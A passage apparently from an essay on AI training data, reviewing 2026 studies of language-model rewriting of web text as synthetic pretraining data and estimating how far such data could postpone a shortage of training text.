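Experiments on synthetic data are more informative. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite web pages as tutorials, tables, question-and-answer lists, or mathematical explanations. They first used plentiful web text and an existing rewriter, SmolLM2. The best share of rewrites in the training data for predicting general text rose from under 10% at 3 × 10^18 FLOP to 32% at 10^22 FLOP, even when they counted the compute used for rewriting. At 10^22 FLOP, using 32% rewrites lowered the average loss over 16 sources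 of text from 1.061 to 0.983 bits per byte. The model trained on this mix also beat SmolLM2 itself on ten of the sources.

Much of this gain looks like distillation. About a third of it came from computer code alone, where the loss fell from 1.106 to 0.694. On WikiText-103, the loss fell only from 0.682 to 0.673. SmolLM2 had trained on much more code than the web pages contained, so its rewrites could include things a model couldn't learn from the original pages. The accounting also leaves out SmolLM2's own training, which took about ten times as much compute as training the new model.

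Roberts and colleagues avoid this problem in their other experiment. They used only 5 billion tokens of web text, and the rewriter was trained on those same tokens and was the same size as the model it would help train. When a 3-billion-parameter model was trained on the original text alone, its loss got worse after three epochs. Adding rewrites gave a lower loss than the best run on original text at every model size they tried, up to 3 billion parameters. A model can therefore learn more from a fixed amount of text when it is also trained on rewrites of that text.

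The size of the increase is harder to estimate, partly because rewriting also changes the style of the text. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), for example, a model rephrases web pages as Wikipedia articles. Training on the rephrased pages would probably lower a model's loss on a Wikipedia benchmark even if it learned nothing from them but the style.

*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports that synthetic text generated from a limited corpus was equivalent to 5.2 times as many distinct tokens as repeating the corpus. If this held for the largest corpora, which is a big assumption, it would only postpone a shortage. The optimal amount of training text grows roughly as the square root of compute, so 5.2 times as much text would support 27 times as much compute. That is about 2.3 years of compute growth at 4.1×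 per year, or about eight years at 1.5×.
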